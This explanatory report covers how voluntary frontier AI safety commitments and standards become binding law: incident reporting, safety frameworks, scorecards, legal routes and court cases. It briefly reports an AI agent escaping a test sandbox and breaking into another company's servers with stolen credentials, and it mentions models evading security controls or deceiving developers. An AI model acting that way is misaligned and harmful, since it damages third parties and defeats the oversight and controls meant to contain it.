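# From voluntary to statutory AI safety standards: how drafts become law and why successive governments matter

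## What changes when a voluntary AI safety standard becomes law?

AI safety standards are written rules for building, testing and releasing AI systems without causing serious harm. Most of the rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) began as company promises, internal company policies, codes and technical committee drafts that nobody had to follow. Legislatures have since turned some of them into law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts legal duties on the developers of general-purpose models. California passed a frontier AI law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois now have comparable acts, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

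Turning a voluntary standard into law changes who decides whether a company has complied and what they can do if it hasn't, though the wording of the rule may barely change.

### The documents and their names

People use the names of these texts loosely. A technical standard is a published document, usually from a standards body, that sets requirements or methods for a product, process or organisation. While the committee is still working on the text, it is a draft standard, and anything in it may change before adoption. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company has no legal obligation to make or keep. A code of practice describes how to meet a principle or a duty. Its legal effect can range from none to strong evidence that a company has complied, so readers can infer very little about that effect from the word "code" alone.

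A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it does when those risks reach set levels. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes in some detail what a framework should contain. The text is available in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Under the code, the developer sets tiers of risk and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It also estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far, and records who in the company is responsible.

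A rule is statutory when it rests on an act of a legislature, so a regulator or court can enforce it. The act itself is primary legislation. Secondary legislation is the detailed rules that ministers or agencies make under powers the act gives them, and it is usually quicker to make and undo. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, involves both. Legislators wrote the duty to report safety incidents into the act, but let the state's Office of Emergency Services decide by regulation whether companies may follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead. The office must withdraw that permission if the federal rule stops being equivalent.

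### Who writes standards, and how

The main international bodies are ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, which publish AI standards jointly. Europe has three bodies: CEN and CENELEC, which work as a pair, and ETSI, which began in telecommunications. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes voluntary guidance for companies. Government AI institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart CAISI, test models and develop testing methods. AI companies also write their own safety frameworks.

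Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the safety chapter of the EU's code over nine months, with several rounds of comment from developers and civil society.

Formal standards go through a more laborious process. According to ISO, someone first proposes a new standard, and the national bodies on the relevant committee have three months to vote on it. A simple majority must approve, and at least five members must actively support the project and nominate experts. Those experts write working drafts as individuals, not as national delegates. Once they agree, the committee's national members comment and vote on a committee draft, in as many rounds as they need to reach consensus.

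The text then goes to all ISO members for three months, during which the public can comment through the national bodies. To pass, the draft needs two-thirds of the committee's participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. A final two-month yes-or-no ballot follows with the same thresholds, and then ISO publishes the standard.

The three ballots with a stated length take eight months in total, not counting the drafting, which takes longest. The AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, a British guide to the field, adds a last stage of review, which standards bodies generally carry out at least every five years, though AI standards will probably need revision more often. Participants in a discussion summarised in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, wanted the whole process to be much faster.

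The slow parts of writing a standard deserve some criticism, but they are also why it can represent more than one company. A developer can publish its own safety framework and rewrite it a month later without asking anyone. Neither the standard nor the framework is binding by itself. ISO has no power over AI companies, and a successful final ballot means only that the text is finished.

### One practice at five degrees of bindingness

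There are several degrees of obligation between a voluntary standard and one backed by penalties. Incident reporting illustrates them well because the practice is simple. When something goes badly wrong with a model, the developer tells somebody outside the company.

A real case also provides a test. In July 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI announced this itself on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

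On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on independent audits and internal controls, which the White House published. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. It is morally rather than legally binding, as the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) suggests. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that in early December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. With these dates, outsiders can see whether a company has missed a deadline, but they still cannot make it comply.

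If a company promises to report incidents on terms like these, only the company has to act, and it decides what counts as an incident, whom to tell and when. Nobody has the authority to check. Breaking the promise does some damage to its reputation, if anyone finds out. Companies can also draft the terms themselves. According to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, people familiar with the drafting said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had circulated the preliminary version of the accord. Such promises still have some value. By 30 September OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models, including cases in which a model had got past an organisation's security controls.

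Even when no law requires a company to make safety promises, a false promise to the public may count as deception, which public prosecutors can pursue under consumer laws much older than AI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, then issued a subpoena, and sued the company on 16 November. Boone reported that Bonta calls OpenAI's assurances about safety and security deceptive and its conduct a public nuisance, and wants a judge to order changes and take away any profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The Florida Attorney General's Office had already sued OpenAI in June, alleging among other things that the company falsely assured users that its product was safe.

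A company that has publicly said it will report incidents must do so or risk a lawsuit. An attorney general with subpoena powers checks whether it has, normally after the harm has occurred. A court can order the company to change its practices and impose financial consequences. It is uncertain how well this works for broad safety assurances, because the California case is only weeks old. This approach also gives companies a reason not to promise to report incidents, since they can't be sued for breaking a promise they never made.

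A buyer can make a safety duty a condition of purchase by writing it into the contract. For example, a health ministry might refuse to buy access to a model unless the developer agrees to report serious faults to it within three days. The ministry then checks that the developer complies, and a breach can end the contract or lead to a claim for damages. The duty doesn't bind companies that don't want the business, but a contract with a large enough customer may influence developers as much as a statute. A contract can even take precedence over a statute in some cases, since SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body.

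**A code that counts as evidence.** Here the law imposes a general duty and a voluntary code describes one way to meet it. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. A code, presented on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), fills in the detail, and the Commission accepts adherence to it as a way for signatories to show compliance. Signatories track serious incidents and report them to the Commission and national authorities, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the deadline depends on the kind of harm. The code's drafters added that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and that companies need to keep records in advance because the relevant information is often scattered or overwritten by the time they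 notice an incident.

A developer may decline to sign the code of practice and prove compliance with the AI Act in some other way. Signing does not guarantee compliance either, since under the code's own text adherence is not conclusive evidence. A company that ignores the code's reporting deadline has therefore not broken the law by that fact alone, but it has lost its easiest defence and must still meet the duty in the Act. The Commission's AI Office checks compliance. Since August 2026, a year after the duties began, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model or have it recalled. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists these powers.

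When a voluntary standard becomes law, developers have a legal duty to follow it and can face penalties if they don't. SB 53 requires every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES must review developers' reports, and it runs an online portal, introduced in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, where members of the public can also report incidents. Developers that fail to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring the case. The fine applies only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million,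 though smaller developers must still report incidents.

In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported that California said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, although it looks like the kind of event such a law is for. The act's definition of an incident explains much of why, because an agent can do a lot of hacking without meeting any of its four criteria. An incident counts if someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and death or injury results, or if loss of control of a model causes death or injury. It also counts if a catastrophic risk comes to pass, which in the act means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. The fourth criterion is that a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a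 test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

So the most binding of the five arrangements did not require a report of the best-known incident of the year, but a suit alleging deception and public nuisance brought the company to court. More binding does not mean broader, because a statute has to limit what it covers, and anything outside that limit is still voluntary. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

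### Three problems of the transition

The Hugging Face case illustrates the problem of turning a voluntary standard's text into law. A company can promise to report "serious" incidents without giving further details, but legislators must decide what counts as serious, who reports, to whom and how soon. They must also choose a legal technique, such as copying the standard's text into an act or referring to the standard by name.

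When a voluntary standard becomes law, someone has to judge whether its practices are ready to be compulsory. California's legislators explained in the findings of SB 53 that they acted because, although the major developers already published safety frameworks, not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Other practices are less settled. In the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), UK ministers decided that the market was too immature for certifying the methods that outside firms use to check AI systems, partly because a certificate might imply a consensus that does not exist. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, points out that acting early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. Incident reporting is probably one of the easier cases, because an agency can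 receive a report about an unsafe model without knowing how to make a safe one.

The last problem is keeping the work going when governments change. A standard that takes years to write and comes up for review after five can easily outlast a four-year presidential term or the ministers who asked for it. Even a finished law needs time. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, but the first annual summary of reported incidents is not due until January 2027. A new government can drop a voluntary accord by losing interest in it, but repealing a statute takes a vote. A statute still depends on an agency with the staff and instructions to apply it, and a new government can change both without amending the law.

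## What have AI companies promised voluntarily, and have they kept to it?

AI companies made their best-known safety promises to governments at the White House in July 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England that November, and at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024. They have kept some of these promises and dropped others. For many of the promises, nobody outside the companies can tell whether they have been kept.

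### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from thieves and insiders, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. Finally, they agreed to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do, research risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

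Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of the time. The companies intended to keep to the commitments until regulations on much the same issues came into force, and the Biden administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

The Bletchley promises were vaguer. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the meeting, political leaders and AI companies "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models, before and after release. The statement doesn't list anything a particular company must do. A minister went further, telling the UK Parliament that the companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and that the UK welcomed commitments to let its new AI Safety Institute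 test models before release. In late April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed to this had not yet given the institute access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. It is hard to say whether they had broken their promise or were just slow to keep it, since the chair's statement set no date for access.

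At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen companies, including Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, so outsiders could check whether they had done it. Four more companies joined later. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and to explain how it will keep its models below them. If it can't, it must "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies could change their approach if they publicly explained why. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany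 it.

### What a safety framework contains

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe four parts that a framework should have, borrowing from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. First, the developer identifies how its models could cause a catastrophe, such as by helping someone to make a biological weapon. It then decides how much risk it will accept and turns that into "if-then" rules. For example, if a model passes a certain test of biological knowledge, its safeguards must block a certain share of attempts to extract that knowledge for misuse.

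The third part describes the protections, such as security against theft of the weights, filters on what users can ask, and evidence that the model won't misbehave on its own. The last part covers who makes the decisions and who checks them. The framework should commit the developer to pausing if it can't provide the level of protection its own rules require.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the protections each would need, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put those protections in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The only other companies with detailed policies before the Seoul summit were OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

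The practice spread quickly after Seoul, and by late 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. Some might have done so anyway because the EU's rules were coming, but a public deadline probably helped.

Eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no document at all (01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu), while IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind. The six include all three Chinese signatories (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in July 2026. This is the clearest failure in the record, because anyone can check whether a document exists.

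### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check on whether companies kept the White House commitments. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and looks for evidence in what the 16 companies had themselves published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

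The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Some of that gap may come from asking the same things of very different businesses, since several later signatories mostly don't develop their own models.

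Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average score for that commitment was about 17%. The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but that is too high to match its company scores. Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92%, largely because many of them make no audio or image models and got the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

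A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, though it may have done so privately. Companies agreed to publish what they did only under the commitment on public reporting, and they have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the eight companies that scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because a reward that nobody has heard of is unlikely to attract many reports.

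High scores also call for some caution. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they'd want to report anyway to sell the models. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making a commitment, companies should report what they did about it, partly to show whether they changed anything.

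Stelling and colleagues scored what the twelve published frameworks commit companies to against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores are low, but the researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, taken from industries with decades of practice. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could promise much more than they do by adopting provisions that others already have.

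Ten of the twelve companies got at least half marks for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. A company can hardly break a promise worded like that, so checking whether it kept the promise reveals little.

Firmer wording makes breaches easier to spot. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, where developers usually publish them. An earlier draft of the framework also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded these thresholds, which the final version, published in August 2025, left out.

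The newest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Fortune (2025) reported that the top three also got a C+ or C in the previous edition.

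These grades measure how safe the reviewers think a company's practices are, so a company could keep every promise it made and still fail. The reviewers decided for themselves how much each indicator counted. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights for others to inspect and adapt.

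Rankings depend heavily on what people choose to score. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments. The institute's panel looked at a wider range of conduct and put DeepMind well ahead. Neither group could check what happened inside the companies, and the institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Public information can show whether a promised document exists and how firm its wording is, but checking whether a company follows it requires access to the company's records and staff.

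### Should the promises stay voluntary?

Supporters of voluntary rules say legislatures are too slow for AI. The Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) makes this case for "soft law", meaning guidelines, codes and private standards that courts can't directly enforce. The Technology Liberation Front (2022), a technology policy blog, argues that soft law can complement formal rules and sometimes replace them.

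Safety frameworks are the best example in favor of voluntary commitments. Anthropic published one when no law required it to, and the people who wrote it worked alongside those building the models. The company could also correct it quickly. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and version 3.3 on 26 May, according to Anthropic's version history. Legislatures very rarely amend an act three times in three months. Safety testing was also immature when companies announced their first promises (the White House text called it "an open area of scientific inquiry"), and a statute passed in 2023 could easily have locked in tests that were soon obsolete.

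Critics can point to version 3.0 of the same document, in which Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The pledge presumably did little to constrain Anthropic in 2023, when its models were much weaker, but by 2026 keeping it could have meant falling behind.

Anthropic explained the rewrite publicly, as it had agreed to do in the Seoul commitments, saying that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for risk reports and external review of them, and the Future of Life Institute's panel still gave Anthropic the highest grade for its framework. So the rewrite wasn't simply a retreat. But the pause was supposed to stop the company from building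 a dangerous model, and reports don't do that.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues had warned in 2025 that if each company measures its risks against its competitors', they can all lower their standards together without any appearing reckless. The same researchers found that companies often revise their frameworks without logging what changed and why, so outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker promise.

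The companies' own explanation is a fairly strong argument for legislation. If a developer can't pause alone without falling behind its rivals, a rule that also binds those rivals removes much of the problem. Some of it remains, because a national law may not reach competitors abroad. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

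### Voluntary rules as a foundation for law

In *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, Liu (2026) argues that governments should use voluntary rules to try out ideas while a technology is changing fast, then turn what works into enforceable law. Liu thinks the move to law won't happen by itself and wants policymakers to plan for it from the start. Liu was responding to Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which asks companies to submit unreleased models for voluntary federal review.

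Liu relies on two American cases. NIST published a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework in 2014. Two years later, officials reorganised the annual security audits of federal agencies around it, and in 2017 a presidential order required agencies to report on how they were implementing it. Agencies that did badly risked cuts to their technology budgets. The framework then spread to government contractors, and states such as Ohio and Utah gave companies that followed it a legal defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

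The second case is the Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles announced in 2012 that the administration said it wanted Congress to make law. A draft bill followed in 2015, but industry thought it would hold back innovation, privacy groups thought it was full of loopholes, and nobody in Congress sponsored it. Liu concludes that the cybersecurity framework succeeded because the government already controlled the budgets and contracts of those it wanted to bind, but had no such control over Facebook or Google. For AI, Liu recommends that the government use its power as a customer.

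Two cases can't establish much, especially since privacy was also the more divisive subject. The successful case, the cybersecurity framework, is only a partial success by Liu's standard. It is still voluntary for most private companies, and it became compulsory for federal agencies through executive orders, which the next president can cancel by signing another.

AI is better evidence that voluntary rules can lead to statute. According to GovAI, company safety frameworks have served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for frontier AI laws in California and New York. These laws bind private companies directly, an approach that failed for consumer privacy. Purchasing power is therefore not the only way to make voluntary rules binding, although Congress has not yet followed the states.

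Liu's claim that voluntary rules shouldn't replace law also holds up reasonably well, at least for promises that become hard to keep. But legislators who build on company texts get whatever the companies are promising at the time, a risk Liu doesn't discuss. A legislature that copied Anthropic's framework into law in 2024 would have made the pause compulsory, while one that waited for version 3.0 would have required the risk reports instead.

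## By what legal routes can a standard be made binding?

Legislatures can make a standard binding by seven main routes, which differ mostly in who controls the text after the law passes. That can be legislators, officials, a private standards body or the company that has to comply. Many laws combine two or three routes.

### Copying the text into an act

Canada's Parliament copied a voluntary standard almost whole into its privacy law for businesses. In 1996 the Canadian Standards Association published a model code for protecting personal information, which companies, consumer groups and officials had negotiated. In 2000 Parliament put the code's text in a schedule to the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act and required organisations to comply with it. Many of the code's provisions used "should", so Parliament added a clause explaining that the word indicates only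 a recommendation in the schedule.

When a legislature copies a standard's text into an act, legislators decide exactly what becomes law, and anyone can read it free of charge. Updating it is harder, because even if the standards body revises its own document, the copy in the act stays the same until the legislature amends it. The schedule to Canada's privacy act still had the 1996 wording in January 2025, when a bill to replace it lapsed because Parliament's session ended. General privacy principles can remain fairly useful despite such a delay, but a list of tests for AI models would probably become outdated.

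### Naming the standard in a law

A legislature or agency can make a standard binding through incorporation by reference, which means naming the standard in a law without copying its text. Everyone the law covers must then follow the standard.

US federal agencies routinely make private standards binding by referring to them in regulations. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would be unlawful or impractical, in which case they must explain why. ICC, a publisher of building codes, says in *OMB Finalizes OMB A-119 Guidance* (2016) that Congress took the act's basic requirements from a Reagan-era White House policy. The current version of that policy, the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), guides agencies on when to use private standards and how to refer to them.

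An agency first proposes a rule and explains in the preamble how people can obtain the standard. After public comment, the agency needs approval from the Director of the Federal Register, who runs the government's official gazette. The final rule must include the standard's date and edition, a statement that the standard is a requirement, and details of where readers can examine a copy, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

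Under part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), approval to incorporate a standard by reference covers only one edition. Companies must therefore keep following that edition, even after it is revised, until the agency goes through the process again. State and local laws have the same problem. Philadelphia, for example, adopted the 2018 International Building Code, which names standards from the American standards body ASTM. Ten of those standards were the subject of a lawsuit, and ASTM has since updated nine of them, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). The old editions are still the law wherever the 2018 code applies.

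A moving reference binds people to whichever edition of a standard is current. This keeps the law up to date, but it lets a private committee change the law without the agreement of any legislator or official. American courts have been wary of such arrangements since 1936, when the Supreme Court struck down an act that let some coal producers set binding labour terms for the rest.

Congress found a compromise for toys in the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which made ASTM's toy safety standard compulsory. When ASTM revises it, the new edition becomes binding 180 days after ASTM notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission, unless the commission decides within 90 days that the revision doesn't improve safety. A similar rule might suit standards for testing AI models, if the responsible agency had staff who could judge a revision that quickly.

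### Presuming that a company complies

In the EU, legislators usually write broad "essential requirements" into a law and leave the technical detail to a harmonised standard. A company that follows the standard is presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers. A company can choose not to follow the standard, but then it has to show another way that it meets the law.

Regulation 1025/2012 governs the process. The Commission sends CEN, CENELEC or ETSI a request that describes the standard it needs and sets a deadline. The standards body has a month to accept or refuse. If it accepts, its committees write the standard and the Commission checks the result against the request. The presumption of conformity starts when the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw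 the citation. A new edition needs a new citation, so the citation is also a kind of fixed reference.

The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital parts, uses this route. The first European standard to support it came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it. The AI Act uses the same route for high-risk AI systems.

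European standards take six years on average. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that it thinks would cut this to four (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). It would set clearer deadlines, let companies use interim documents to support conformity until the full standard is finished, and allow other standards organisations to help with urgent or specialised work. Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to it. Even four years is a long time in AI, as the White House commitments of 2023 are less than four years old.

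### Letting an agency set the standard

Legislators can also require standards and leave an agency or minister to write them. The US National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 did this for cars. Congress required that the standards be practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective terms. It also told the government to issue the first ones by the end of January 1967, based on existing standards. Officials could therefore start quickly with what the industry and government buyers already used, then make the rules stricter.

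The agency publishes a draft, takes comments and issues a final rule. It can revise a standard in the same way without going back to Congress. Manufacturers can challenge a rule in court. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent back part of a rule on airbags because the agency hadn't specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough for the test to be objective.

An agency can reverse its rules after a change of government, but it has to justify doing so. In 1981, under the new Reagan administration, the car safety agency cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 1983 that the agency hadn't given adequate reasons. So a rule made under an act can be considerably harder to drop than a White House accord, although both come from the executive.

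### Using an approved code as evidence

The UK's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers so far as is reasonably practicable. That duty is very general, so the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, approves codes of practice that explain how to handle particular dangers, such as legionella bacteria in water systems. The regulator can write a code itself or approve someone else's. It has to consult other bodies and get a minister's consent, but Parliament doesn't vote on the code. It can revise or withdraw a code by the same procedure.

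Breaking an approved code is not an offence in itself. But if prosecutors show that an employer ignored a relevant part of the code, the court must treat the breach of the legal duty as proved unless the employer shows that it complied with the duty in some other way. The EU's code for general-purpose AI is weaker, because signing it does not bring even the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

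Combining a legal duty with a code of practice suits a field where methods change quickly. The duty stays in force while the regulator updates the code, and a company may use a better method than the one in the code. A small company without safety experts may still treat the code as compulsory, because proving that an alternative is just as good can cost more than following the code.

### Making a company follow its own policy

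California's Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003 requires commercial websites that collect personal information from Californians to post a privacy policy. The law lists topics the policy must cover but lets the company decide most of what it promises. A company breaks the law if it knowingly fails to follow its policy, or if its failure is negligent and material. SB 53 applies the same idea to safety frameworks.

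Legislators can pass a law requiring companies to follow their own safety policies without agreeing on a technical standard, and companies can revise those policies whenever they like, within limits set by the act. This flexibility is also a weakness, because a company can promise little, and it can usually remove an inconvenient promise before changing its conduct. Legislators can reduce the problem by specifying what the policies must contain at a minimum and requiring companies to explain any changes.

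### Contracts and licences

A government can require a standard as a condition of doing business with it. US defence contractors that handle sensitive information must follow a cybersecurity standard from NIST because the Pentagon's purchasing rules write it into their contracts. Those rules originally required whichever version was current when the department invited bids. In May 2024, just before NIST published a new version, the department told its buyers in a memo to keep using the old one for the time being, because officials didn't want thousands of suppliers to change systems at once.

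Procurement can reach a large part of an economy. Public purchases amount to around 15% of the EU's GDP, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*.

Licence conditions are much stronger than contract terms, because a company can turn down government work but can't operate without a licence. American nuclear plants, for example, must follow named editions of an engineering society's code for pressure vessels. But legislators must first create the licensing system, which is a far bigger step than adding a clause to a contract.

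### The court cases

Once a private standard has legal effects, courts have to decide whether it is law and whether people can read it for free. The leading European case on the first question concerned a youth centre in Dublin, which James Elliott Construction built on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The builder spent €1.5 million on repairs, then sued. An Irish court found that the stone did not meet the Irish version of a European harmonised standard, particularly on sulphur. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's highest court whether it had jurisdiction to interpret the standard.

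The Court of Justice of the European Union (2016) decided that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal "forms part of EU law". People have to consult the standard to know whether a product is legally presumed to comply. A private body wrote it, but the Commission started, managed and monitored the work, and the standard had no legal effect until the Commission published its reference. The judges accepted that companies could prove compliance by other means, but didn't think this removed the standard's legal effects.

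The ruling also held that the presumption of conformity, which lets a product that follows a harmonised standard onto the EU market, doesn't oblige a national court in a contract dispute to presume that the product is fit for its purpose, or to accept only the test methods in the standard. A supplier that follows the standard can therefore still lose a lawsuit to a customer.

Governments are more constrained, because the construction law in this case barred member states from adding their own requirements for products that met the standard. Germany had lost a court case in 2014 for trying to do so. If courts took the same view of AI systems, a weak European standard could stop a country from setting stricter requirements.

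Lawyers disagree about how broadly to read the judgment. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) reads it as concerning only the court's power to answer questions from national judges. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, thinks it prepares the way for judges to become much more involved in technical standards. The narrow reading has looked harder to defend since March 2024, when the court repeated, in a case about access to documents, that harmonised standards are part of EU law.

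That case began in 2018, when two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused because of the standards bodies' copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in case C-588/21 P, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure.

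CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) points out that the judges left the standards bodies' copyright intact. Even so, the Commission may now have to give the copyrighted texts to anyone who asks. At a March 2026 hearing organised by the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body, the Commission official Guillaume Roty interpreted the court's position more broadly, saying it meant that standards should be "public, free, and accessible". The October proposal would create free repositories for standards developed under EU law.

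In the United States, people affected by an incorporated standard must have reasonable, though not necessarily free, access to it. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, Circular A-119 lists factors for agencies to weigh, including the cost of a copy, whether the standards body will let people read the text online during the comment period, and whether it can supply a summary the public would understand. When petitioners asked for stronger rules on access, officials replied in the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation By Reference* (2013) that the changes went beyond their legal powers.

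American courts have gone further through copyright law. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington held that Public.Resource.Org could post standards incorporated into law for free, because such non-commercial publication is fair use. UpCodes, a for-profit company that posts building standards and sells extra features to subscribers, was a harder case. ASTM sued it over the ten standards in the 2018 building code. On 7 April 2026 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, refused to order UpCodes to take them down while the case continues.

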